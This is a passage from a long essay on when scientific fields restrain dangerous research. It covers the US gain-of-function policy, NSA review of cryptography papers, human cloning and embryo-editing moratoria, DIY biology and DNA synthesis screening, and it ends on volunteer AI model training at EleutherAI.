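An executive order of May 2025 began another round of rule-making on gain-of-function research. NIH told its grantees within days how it would carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. But the White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the policy that was supposed to follow. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for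 the delay. The policy was published on 20 July 2026.

Most of the requirements the United States Government added concern honesty, because the system relies on scientists to report their own work. UCSF faced no comparable requirements in 1977. Researchers must now state in writing whether a proposal falls into a restricted category, and an official at their institution must certify the application under penalty of law. A new independent body will review borderline projects and may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no concern. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something that may be prohibited, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Grant agreements must also treat compliance as relevant to payment, so a false statement could expose an institution to a fraud claim and the loss of its grants.

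The policy is much less demanding of journals. It suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work but does not require it.

Some of these controls are not yet in place. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until it issues its own requirements, and agencies have until 17 November 2026, 120 days after the policy's release, to publish guidance. Infectious-disease experts critical of the rules told Infection Control Today, in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

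The United States may also be losing some of its influence over research abroad, because laboratories that lose American grants no longer have to obey the conditions attached to them. American officials had a say over Fouchier's work in the Netherlands largely because they had paid for it. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that NIH awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year to projects with foreign components in the fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and 38% fewer in 2025 and 2026. The new policy also bars federal money for life-science research in countries of concern.

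That loss of influence may be smaller than it looks, because funding a laboratory doesn't guarantee control over it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had received NIH money, but after the pandemic it refused to cooperate with its American partner, and investigators could not retrieve its records. A funder's threat to withdraw money is weakest when a laboratory's own government supports it and wants it to refuse.

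### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Flu researchers disagreed among themselves about the danger, whereas academic cryptographers in the late 1970s mostly rejected the idea that their work needed restraint. Cryptography was then one of the smallest fields a government has tried to influence. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

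The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that published research on codes might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, or show them that their existing ones were weak. The research might also shorten the life of American cipher equipment, some of which had been in use since shortly after the Second World War.

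In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, a member who gave only his home address, wrote to warn that the presentations might violate arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA, but its director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend them if the government prosecuted, but the government took no action.

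The government could also order inventors to keep the contents of patent applications secret. When the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep its principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978. Secrecy orders carried heavy penalties, but they covered only inventions that somebody tried to patent, so a researcher could avoid them by publishing without applying.

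Funding seemed a more promising point of control. The National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals in cryptography, but insisted that the agency give reasons for any objection, and kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, and invited them to discuss NSA funding instead. The NSF funded both, but required Adleman to show it any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to the same wording and negotiated a version it could accept.

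In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. Under their plan, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency's advice could appeal to a committee of five, but neither authors nor publishers would have to follow the outcome. Davida, the only member who dissented, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems.

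By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this system. It judged that two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. He does not say what changes, if any, the authors made.

Participation was higher than might be expected of a voluntary system. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the system had been running for about a year, the 46 papers submitted would be nearly half of the field's output or more. But this doesn't show that the system could have stopped a dangerous result, because authors who expected the NSA to object had the most reason not to submit and faced no penalty for refusing. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and expected the risk to grow as private companies drew more people into the field.

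MIT sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other researchers for comment, so other people already had copies by the time the agency could object. The RSA method had been in print since 1978.

The case counts against the idea that small, close-knit fields naturally hold back. Cryptographers knew one another well, which made it easier for them to resist together. They did not share a belief that their work was dangerous, and many saw strong encryption as protection for businesses that were starting to rely on electronic communications. Wallerstein similarly warns that too much secrecy could harm national security. The party asking for restraint also had an obvious interest in weak foreign codes, whereas Berg had asked his colleagues to give up experiments that he wanted to do himself.

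Even authors and employers who cooperated could not always keep a paper secret. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group without needing an editor's approval.

### Preprints, company releases and private money

Machine learning researchers now ordinarily publish the way Gilmore did. Most post a preprint, a paper that no referee has yet approved, on the server arXiv, often with the code. Conferences usually choose which papers to accept months later. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, but a paper may already have been public for weeks by the time reviewers read the answer.

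Some organisers did try to keep papers private during review. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs leading conferences on language processing, used to forbid authors to post preprints from a month before the submission deadline until it had decided which papers to accept. The rule was meant to keep reviewers from learning who wrote a paper, not to prevent harm. The association dropped it in January 2024 because authors in a fast-moving field did not want to wait months while rivals published.

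Preprints also make rejection less damaging to researchers. In 1940, a physicist needed the *Physical Review* to establish that a discovery was his. A machine learning researcher can now establish priority with a dated preprint, which others will read and cite whether or not a conference accepts it. Rejection still affects jobs and promotion, especially for students, but it no longer prevents others from using the result.

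The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, along with a preprint and the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. The referees could ask for better evidence and clearer explanations, but they could not have stopped the release if they had judged the model too dangerous, because the weights were already public.

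Preprint servers could also block dangerous papers, and they already refuse some submissions. In 2020 bioRxiv, the main server for biology, stopped accepting papers that proposed covid treatments based only on computer predictions. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because its moderators were receiving too many, and a growing number were written with AI. So the servers can enforce a rule on a large field at short notice. However, arXiv's moderators mainly check whether a paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, and do not assess whether it could help someone cause harm. A server that began to do so would cover most of the field's papers, but a rejected author could post the same file on a personal website within minutes.

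Companies can bypass all of these institutions. A company that trains a large model decides whether to release it and what to publish about it. It can withhold results more effectively than any journal because it controls the only copy. However, whoever makes the decision works for the organisation that stands to profit from the release.

In machine learning too, public funders can intervene earlier than journals or conferences, but they pay for little of the work on the most capable models. The companies that train these models use money from investors and customers, so withholding research grants would mainly stop academics, who can rarely afford to train such models anyway. Grants may still matter for smaller, specialised models, such as those that university biologists build to design proteins or viruses.

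The American government has so far chosen not to use its power to restrict most purely computational research. Its July 2026 policy covers proposals to make a dangerous organism that a computer has designed, but it bars purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, only if a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy mentions the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects. The White House plans instead to convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

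## Large fields that have held back: human cloning and embryo editing

Reproductive medicine is a difficult case for the idea that only small fields can hold back. Thousands of fertility clinics in dozens of countries create human embryos and transfer them to the womb. Patients pay many of these clinics directly, so no single funder could stop a dangerous procedure. Rees thought international membership and commercial pressure made consensus harder to reach, and this field has both. Yet thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has produced a verified human clone. Restraint over editing embryos' genes lasted about three years before one scientist broke it.

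### Dolly and the bans on cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep from an adult cell. They put the nucleus of an udder cell, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. A surrogate ewe then carried the embryo. Only one of 277 such eggs became a lamb.

The same procedure with human cells could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, a woman would carry the embryo to term, and the child would have almost the same DNA as the donor of the nucleus. In research cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo when it is a few days old, which destroys it.

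President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks of the 1997 announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. That June, his bioethics commission concluded that trying to create a child by the same method would be unethical because the method was not safe. People on both sides of the wider debate mostly agree on that point, according to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017). Scientists also organised against reproductive cloning, and 63 science academies wanted a worldwide ban that left research cloning legal (Lorenzi, *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*).

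National laws followed unevenly. The Center for Public Integrity's early article *Dim chance for global cloning ban* cites UNESCO's count of fewer than 30 states out of 191 with a ban. In 2007 the United Nations University put the number at more than 50. The Center for Genetics and Society's undated *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46, less than a quarter of all countries. Britain's 2001 law allows up to ten years in prison, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue*. The United States, with some of the most capable laboratories, has no federal ban. Members of Congress proposed several after Dolly, but none passed, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

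France and Germany asked the UN in 2001 to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. Virtually every government opposed the practice, but they disagreed about research cloning. Some feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of research cloning, while those that wanted to pursue it could not accept a ban on both. After four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It passed on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005), 36 members absent. The declaration calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, which leaves each government to decide how much cloning that covers. Britain voted against it because it did not explicitly allow research cloning,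 according to BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

UNESCO also failed to produce a binding convention. According to Langlois, its working group recommended one in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010, before member states dropped the subject in 2011. They supported a ban again in 2015 but made no practical progress. A survey of thirty countries, *Variations and voids* (2004), had found near-agreement on banning reproductive cloning but on little else. Negotiators could not turn that narrow agreement into a treaty because they could not separate it from the wider argument over embryos.

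### Why nobody has cloned a person

A few people said they would clone a baby anyway. In 2001 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori and the physiologist Panayiotis Zavos announced plans to do so for infertile couples. In December 2002 the head of Clonaid, a company with ties to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. None of them ever supplied a DNA comparison that would have shown whether a baby was a clone. These threats to defect made the restraint firmer. According to *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2021), the projects of Antinori and the Raëlians, together with Dolly, moved governments to act.

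A team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who specialises in bioethics, wrote in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that there had therefore been solid proof for nearly seven years that scientists could clone human embryos. He finds it curious that nobody has tried to clone a person since. The absence of human clones before 2013 may show only that nobody was able to make one. Their absence since then is better evidence of restraint, though by very few people. Only a handful of laboratories have repeated the Oregon work, so reproductive medicine has a huge number of people but few groups capable of cloning.

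Law cannot fully explain this restraint, because many countries never banned cloning. Greely adds that the laws had not changed substantially in two decades, so new bans do not explain why the announcements of the early 2000s stopped.

The failure rate in animals is a stronger explanation. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. With nuclei from fetal cells, they needed 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. With nuclei from adult cells, which would be needed to copy a living person, they used 42 surrogates and got two infants that soon died. Even at the better rate, a human project would need about 23 surrogate mothers for a 90% chance of one healthy child, and most of the pregnancies would fail. A secret project would have trouble recruiting that many women, and no reputable clinic would take part. Cloning mammals is still inefficient and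 expensive, according to Down To Earth's *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*. But the animals that survive can be healthy. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, the opening of a book on human cloning, cites a 2020 study of cloned macaques with no sign of abnormal development. Better technique could therefore remove this obstacle.

Fear of disgrace deters human cloning partly because cloning is technically difficult. Scientists who can clone a human embryo have posts, grants and licences to lose. Antinori, Zavos and the Raëlians cared much less about the opinion of mainstream scientists, but they never showed that they had the skill. If cloning became as easy as ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), people who do not mind disgrace could do it too.

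Much of the moral opposition also rests on safety concerns. In First Things' *The Immoral Research That Would be Required to Make “Reproductive Cloning” Safe*, a commentator who opposes all cloning sees no reason to think scientists would still refuse once the miscarriages and birth defects stopped. Others expect a deeper disgust to hold people back, but the philosopher Joshua May, who tested this in the United States, reported on a BMJ blog that people felt mainly anxious and curious about reproductive cloning. Anxiety seems more likely than disgust to fade as a procedure becomes safer. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues for a ban, also concedes that arguments for cloning may gain support if the safety concerns diminish.

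Demand for human cloning would probably stay weak even if the procedure became safe. IVF and donated eggs or sperm already help many infertile couples, and Greely says in Diena.lt's *Mokslininkai pripažino*, a Lithuanian news article from January 2026, that he sees no compelling reason to clone people. Since 2006, scientists have also been able to reprogramme adult cells to behave much like embryonic stem cells, so fewer laboratories have a reason to practise making cloned embryos, the first half of the procedure. Some demand would remain, however. Companies in China and the United States clone cats and dogs for paying owners, and one grieving, wealthy parent would be enough to bring about the first human clone.

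Two other constraints would remain even if cloning were safe. Someone has to collect the eggs and transfer the embryos, which normally means a clinic that could lose its licence. A clone is also easy to verify by comparing its DNA with the donor's, so anyone who wanted fame for the achievement would have to produce evidence that could be used to prosecute them. A family that wanted no publicity could keep a clone secret, so the lack of a verified clone does not prove that none exists.

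### The 2015 statement and He Jiankui

Embryo editing tested the same field's restraint with a technique much easier than cloning. CRISPR, which biologists developed into a gene-editing tool in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place. Edits to an embryo can pass to the child's descendants. In January 2015 a small group met in Napa, California, including Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped organise the Asilomar conference. The group afterwards urged colleagues not to attempt such edits in patients.

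That December, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington, with Baltimore chairing the organising committee. The committee's closing statement supported laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the particular use was appropriate. The committee set no date and had no power to enforce its statement.

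He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen who had trained in the United States, went ahead with embryo editing. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable CCR5, a gene that the virus uses to enter cells, in their embryos. In November 2018, just before a second summit, in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born in 2019. The medical case was weak, since clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. His edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus.

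Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus, a gene-therapy specialist at Stanford, learned of them early in 2018, argued against them and urged him to consult senior colleagues in China. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, advised him to get ethical approval and understood that he had done so. The Associated Press reported that He Jiankui emailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the pregnancy that April. Mello, an adviser to one of He's companies, disapproved and asked not to hear any more about it. A Stanford inquiry later cleared the university's researchers of taking part.

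None of them raised the alarm publicly. They were used to keeping colleagues' unpublished work confidential, they had no authority over a laboratory in Shenzhen, and no international body existed to receive a warning. Berg, who was willing to be persuaded, had put his experiment on hold after Pollack complained, but He Jiankui ignored similar objections from people he knew and respected. Personal ties alerted the field to the danger early but gave it no way to stop the work. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential system for reporting such research.

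The requirement to work through a clinic failed as well. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics certificate and evaded a rule that barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. It sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui is now free and continues gene-editing research without government support.

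Many governments already had rules on embryo editing. A survey republished by the Genetic Literacy Project as *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of them allowed exceptions. No country expressly permitted it.

| | Reproductive cloning | Embryo editing |
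|---|---|---|
| Change to ordinary IVF | Replace the egg's nucleus | Inject the editing molecules |
| Attempts before success | 21 surrogate monkeys for two healthy infants | Six embryo transfers for He's twin pregnancy |
| Likely customers | Very few people | Families with inherited diseases |
| Countries with bans | More than 50 by 2007 | 75 of 106 surveyed |
| Verified births | None | Three |

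Human cloning and embryo editing both depend on fertility clinics and meet with similar disapproval, and bans on editing are at least as widespread as bans on cloning. They differ most in difficulty and demand, and He Jiankui's case suggests that difficulty is the more important difference. His patients had a safer alternative, so their need hardly explains the project. He was able to proceed because editing adds only a small step to IVF, which puts it within reach of far more groups than cloning.

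Reproductive medicine was equally large in both cases, so its size does not explain why restraint held for human cloning but broke for embryo editing. A shortage of people with the necessary skill, together with law and public opposition, restrained cloning, as personal acquaintance had restrained the physicists of 1940.

### Proposals for a ten-year halt

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Governments would pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and could then permit particular uses under certain conditions. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH, strongly supported the moratorium, but scientists disagreed about it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. Baltimore, who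 did not sign, had proposed a few months earlier with the other organisers of the Hong Kong summit to work out a responsible route to clinical use.

A longer halt is now the leading proposal. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the procedure as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. The call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

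That November, the three organisations responded to companies' plans by repeating their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Their members mostly develop treatments that alter a patient's cells without affecting the patient's children, so they give up little by supporting the moratorium, and it may protect them from a scandal over edited babies. The call is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than Berg's letter, whose signatories included scientists who wanted to do the experiments themselves.

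The advocates were still making their case in August 2026, when *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gave three reasons to wait at least ten years: a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Evidence supports their concern about safety. In June, ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a newer and more precise technique, corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others.

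Medical need is more debatable. Clinics can already test embryos and transfer one without the harmful mutation. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so a couple with four embryos will have at least one unaffected embryo about 94% of the time. But an unaffected embryo does not guarantee a birth. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple at risk of passing on a hereditary bowel cancer. Rounds of IVF gave them only one unaffected embryo, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. They have since invested in an embryo-editing company and given it three affected embryos for research.

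### What the start-ups have done

That company, Origin Genomics in New York, takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests which gene editors might safely correct inherited mutations. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift a ban that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments with edited embryos meant for pregnancy. Tie previously co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 because of what she called a conflict between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. She was once personally involved with He Jiankui, but says he has no part in Origin.

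Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of American and British press reports, says Preventive has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials. Undark reports that a third company, Bootstrap Bio, has similar ambitions.

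None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. Both the 2015 statement and the proposed moratorium allow laboratory work on embryos that are never implanted, but this work brings the technique closer to use. If the companies succeed, they will weaken the safety argument that much of the present agreement depends on.

Critics doubt that the companies will limit themselves to disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that they are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London fears that a mistake made in haste would set back the whole field.

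R. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worries most about "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open where the rules are loose. Of the 106 countries in the policy survey, 31 did not explicitly prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company that found a willing clinic in one of them would not have to wait for Congress to act.

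## Amateurs outside the reach of professional rules

Institutions have restrained professional scientists by threatening their grants, posts and access to journals. Martin Cline lost grants and his post as head of department, and a physicist who defied Gregory Breit's committee in 1940 would have struggled to publish in the *Physical Review*. These threats don't affect a hobbyist who works in a garage with their own money and has no grant, no post and no interest in journals. Such a hobbyist also doesn't need a clinic, investors or customers, as an embryo-editing company does even in a lenient country.

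Whether amateurs endanger restraint depends on how much the work costs, how much skill it takes, and whether it requires materials that suppliers can refuse to sell. Suppose twenty professional laboratories could do a dangerous experiment, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing it in a given year. The chance that all of them hold back that year is 90%. A thousand hobbyists who lack the skill or the materials do not change that figure. If ten of them acquire both, and each has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that everyone holds back falls to 54%.

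### Biology in garages and community laboratories

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biologists run experiments outside universities and companies. According to slides for UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the movement held its first official American meeting in May 2008, and the first American community laboratories, where members share space and equipment, followed in December 2010. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 64 community laboratories and more than 30 active groups in the movement's own directory and suggests the true number is higher.

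The true number could also be lower. In August 2026 the movement's main website, DIYbio.org, revived its long-dormant newsletter, and *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (2026) mentions correcting outdated directory entries. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025), based on interviews with 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Canada and Germany, describes "zombie spaces", groups that look active online but don't answer messages. One British interviewee thought the craze had peaked around 2016 or 2017. By 2022 only two community laboratories in Britain, in London and Cambridge, had the approval they needed for genetic modification.

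Amateurs have more trouble paying rent than getting equipment, and the most trouble acquiring skill. One Canadian founder set up a laboratory for $3,000, and others buy used instruments on eBay. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes amateurs struggling with even rudimentary experiments because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Organisers told Eireiner that newcomers need a lot of individual teaching, which volunteers rarely have time to give.

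Many DIY biologists already have that training, however. In a 2021 survey that Eireiner cites, 76% of respondents held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. Trained biologists who work without an employer's supervision therefore deserve more attention than untrained beginners.

The known activities of such groups are mostly harmless. They teach classes, build cheap instruments and make plants glow. A Canadian member told Eireiner that, despite the movement's potential, "there's not too much to show for it". The Wilson Center's *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* summarises the first survey of the movement, by Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013), which found it far more innocuous than news reports suggested. Daniel Grushkin had helped to found Genspace, a community laboratory in New York, so he was hardly a neutral observer. Eireiner acknowledges that her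 sample favours sociable, well-connected people and may miss those who work alone at home. The evidence is reassuring about community laboratories but is of little use for judging solitary experimenters.

The best-documented biosafety problem came from mail-order gene-editing kits. In 2017 Bavarian officials found that kits meant to contain only a harmless laboratory strain contained bacteria that can cause disease. European health authorities judged the risk to users low.

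### Codes, self-experimenters and the FBI

DIY biologists began writing rules for themselves when they had only a handful of laboratories. In 2011 delegates from five European countries met in London, and delegates from North American groups met in San Francisco. According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, they meant to produce one global code but ended up with two. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven headings with a sentence under each, such as "Adopt safe practices." The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) adds a promise to remain accountable but doesn't say to whom. Neither code sets a penalty, and DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* page notes that nobody has formally revised them since.

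The delegates could speak only for the groups that sent them. In a July discussion on the personal site diyhpl.us (2011), a participant complained that a meeting about the code had been too private and did not represent the online community, where most of the movement was. Anyone who tried to negotiate a moratorium with amateurs would face the same problem.

Individual laboratories have more power than the codes because they can deny people workspace. BioCurious, in California, has a safety committee that can reject experiments with organisms not on its approved list. One of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees thought it was hard to succeed without joining a community whose members know one another. That is probably true of beginners, but a trained biologist can manage alone in a garage.

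Cohesion also varies between countries, and a government can help create it. Canada's public health agency brought DIY biologists together at summits in 2016 and 2020, and several interviewees made lasting contacts there. British organisers were so isolated that they asked Eireiner whether she knew of other British groups.

Peer disapproval has limited force even in communities whose members know one another. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, a biophysicist who sells gene-editing kits, publicly injected himself with DNA intended to make his muscles grow. It had no visible effect. The Food and Drug Administration warned that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves was illegal, and California later required sellers to label such kits as not for self-administration. Eireiner's Canadian interviewees were anxious not to be confused with Zayner, but he did not need their approval, and the publicity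 may have helped him sell kits. His experiment mainly put himself at risk, but one with a contagious virus could also endanger other people.

The FBI was at first hostile to amateur biology. In 2004 it investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, for bioterrorism after police saw bacteria and laboratory equipment in his home. Prosecutors eventually charged him only with mail and wire fraud, over harmless bacteria that a geneticist had obtained for him, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. After DIY biology became a movement, the bureau tried cooperation and invited the movement's leaders to meetings, as the Wilson Center describes. These contacts gave amateurs an authority to which they could report a worry, which the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans lacked.

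### Suppliers who can refuse

DNA suppliers have more control over amateurs than any professional body does. Anyone who wants a gene-length piece of DNA with a chosen sequence usually has to order it, because making one at home is very difficult. The supplier can check who the customer is and compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a refusal affects amateurs as much as professional scientists.

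Companies began screening nucleic acid orders though no law required it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history with the synthesis of poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, which led private groups to write screening software. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Consortium members and some other suppliers also agreed to ship only to businesses, but amateurs report that suppliers do not check whether an address belongs to a business (*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*).

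*Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. That figure probably understates the gap, because large suppliers handle many of the orders and are the most likely to screen, but a person looking for a careless supplier can choose a small one. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, about 70% of them in China, the United States and the European Union.

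Supporters of compulsory screening disagree about how much one careless supplier matters. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA supplier, warns that one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work, which makes screening a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's terms. IFP rejects this view and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars did.

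The comparison with car theft depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. An order sent to a random supplier has a 72% chance of being caught. If only 20% of suppliers screen, the chance is 18%. But if the buyer knows which suppliers do not screen, the chance is zero either way. IFP's modelling found little benefit until at least half of suppliers screen, and IFP wants more than 80% to do so by 2030. It also warns against publishing a list of suppliers that screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) repeated the target in November in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. However, car thieves steal for profit, and someone prepared to start an epidemic may be harder to deter.

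On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 DNA screening rules with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes it. Laboratories that receive federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. A government standards institute will test their screening. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and a violation can make a researcher ineligible for federal funds for up to five years.

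The new penalties exempt private individuals, the people supplier screening is best placed to reach. Amateurs are still allowed to buy from companies that do no screening. Many will be screened anyway if suppliers find it simpler to screen every customer, but the policy does not require this. Certification may also reduce the uncertainty that IFP relies on, because funded laboratories have to know which suppliers are certified.

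Congress could close the gap by passing either of two pending bipartisan bills. In a June open letter, reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), scientists and technology executives asked Congress to make screening compulsory. They noted that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but conceded that the evidence on the present threat is mixed. The struggles of community laboratories also show that answering questions is easier than doing the experiments.

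Other countries have moved slowly too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that Britain has voluntary guidance and China has no national policy, though large Chinese suppliers say they screen orders. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

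New equipment could weaken or strengthen suppliers' control. A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so the November policy requires machines sold to federally funded laboratories to block jobs that a verified screener has not approved. The MIT Media Lab has a $1 million grant to build a laboratory that anyone could use over the internet. The laboratory would make it cheaper for amateurs to start experimenting, but its staff could inspect experiments before running them, which no outsider can do in a private garage.

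### Volunteers who train and adapt AI models

Volunteers in machine learning need no chemicals, and much of the code and text they use is free. Their main constraint has been computing power. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or weights. It sold access through an online service and did not release the weights. The company said it did this for commercial reasons as well as to be able to cut off misuse.

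That July, volunteers on the chat platform Discord formed EleutherAI to build an open equivalent. One founder, Connor Leahy, had decided in 2019 not to release his reproduction of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. He now argued that safety researchers needed open models to study, and that others would soon build similar ones anyway. The group assembled 825 gibibytes of text and began training. The paper on its largest early model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has only seventeen authors.

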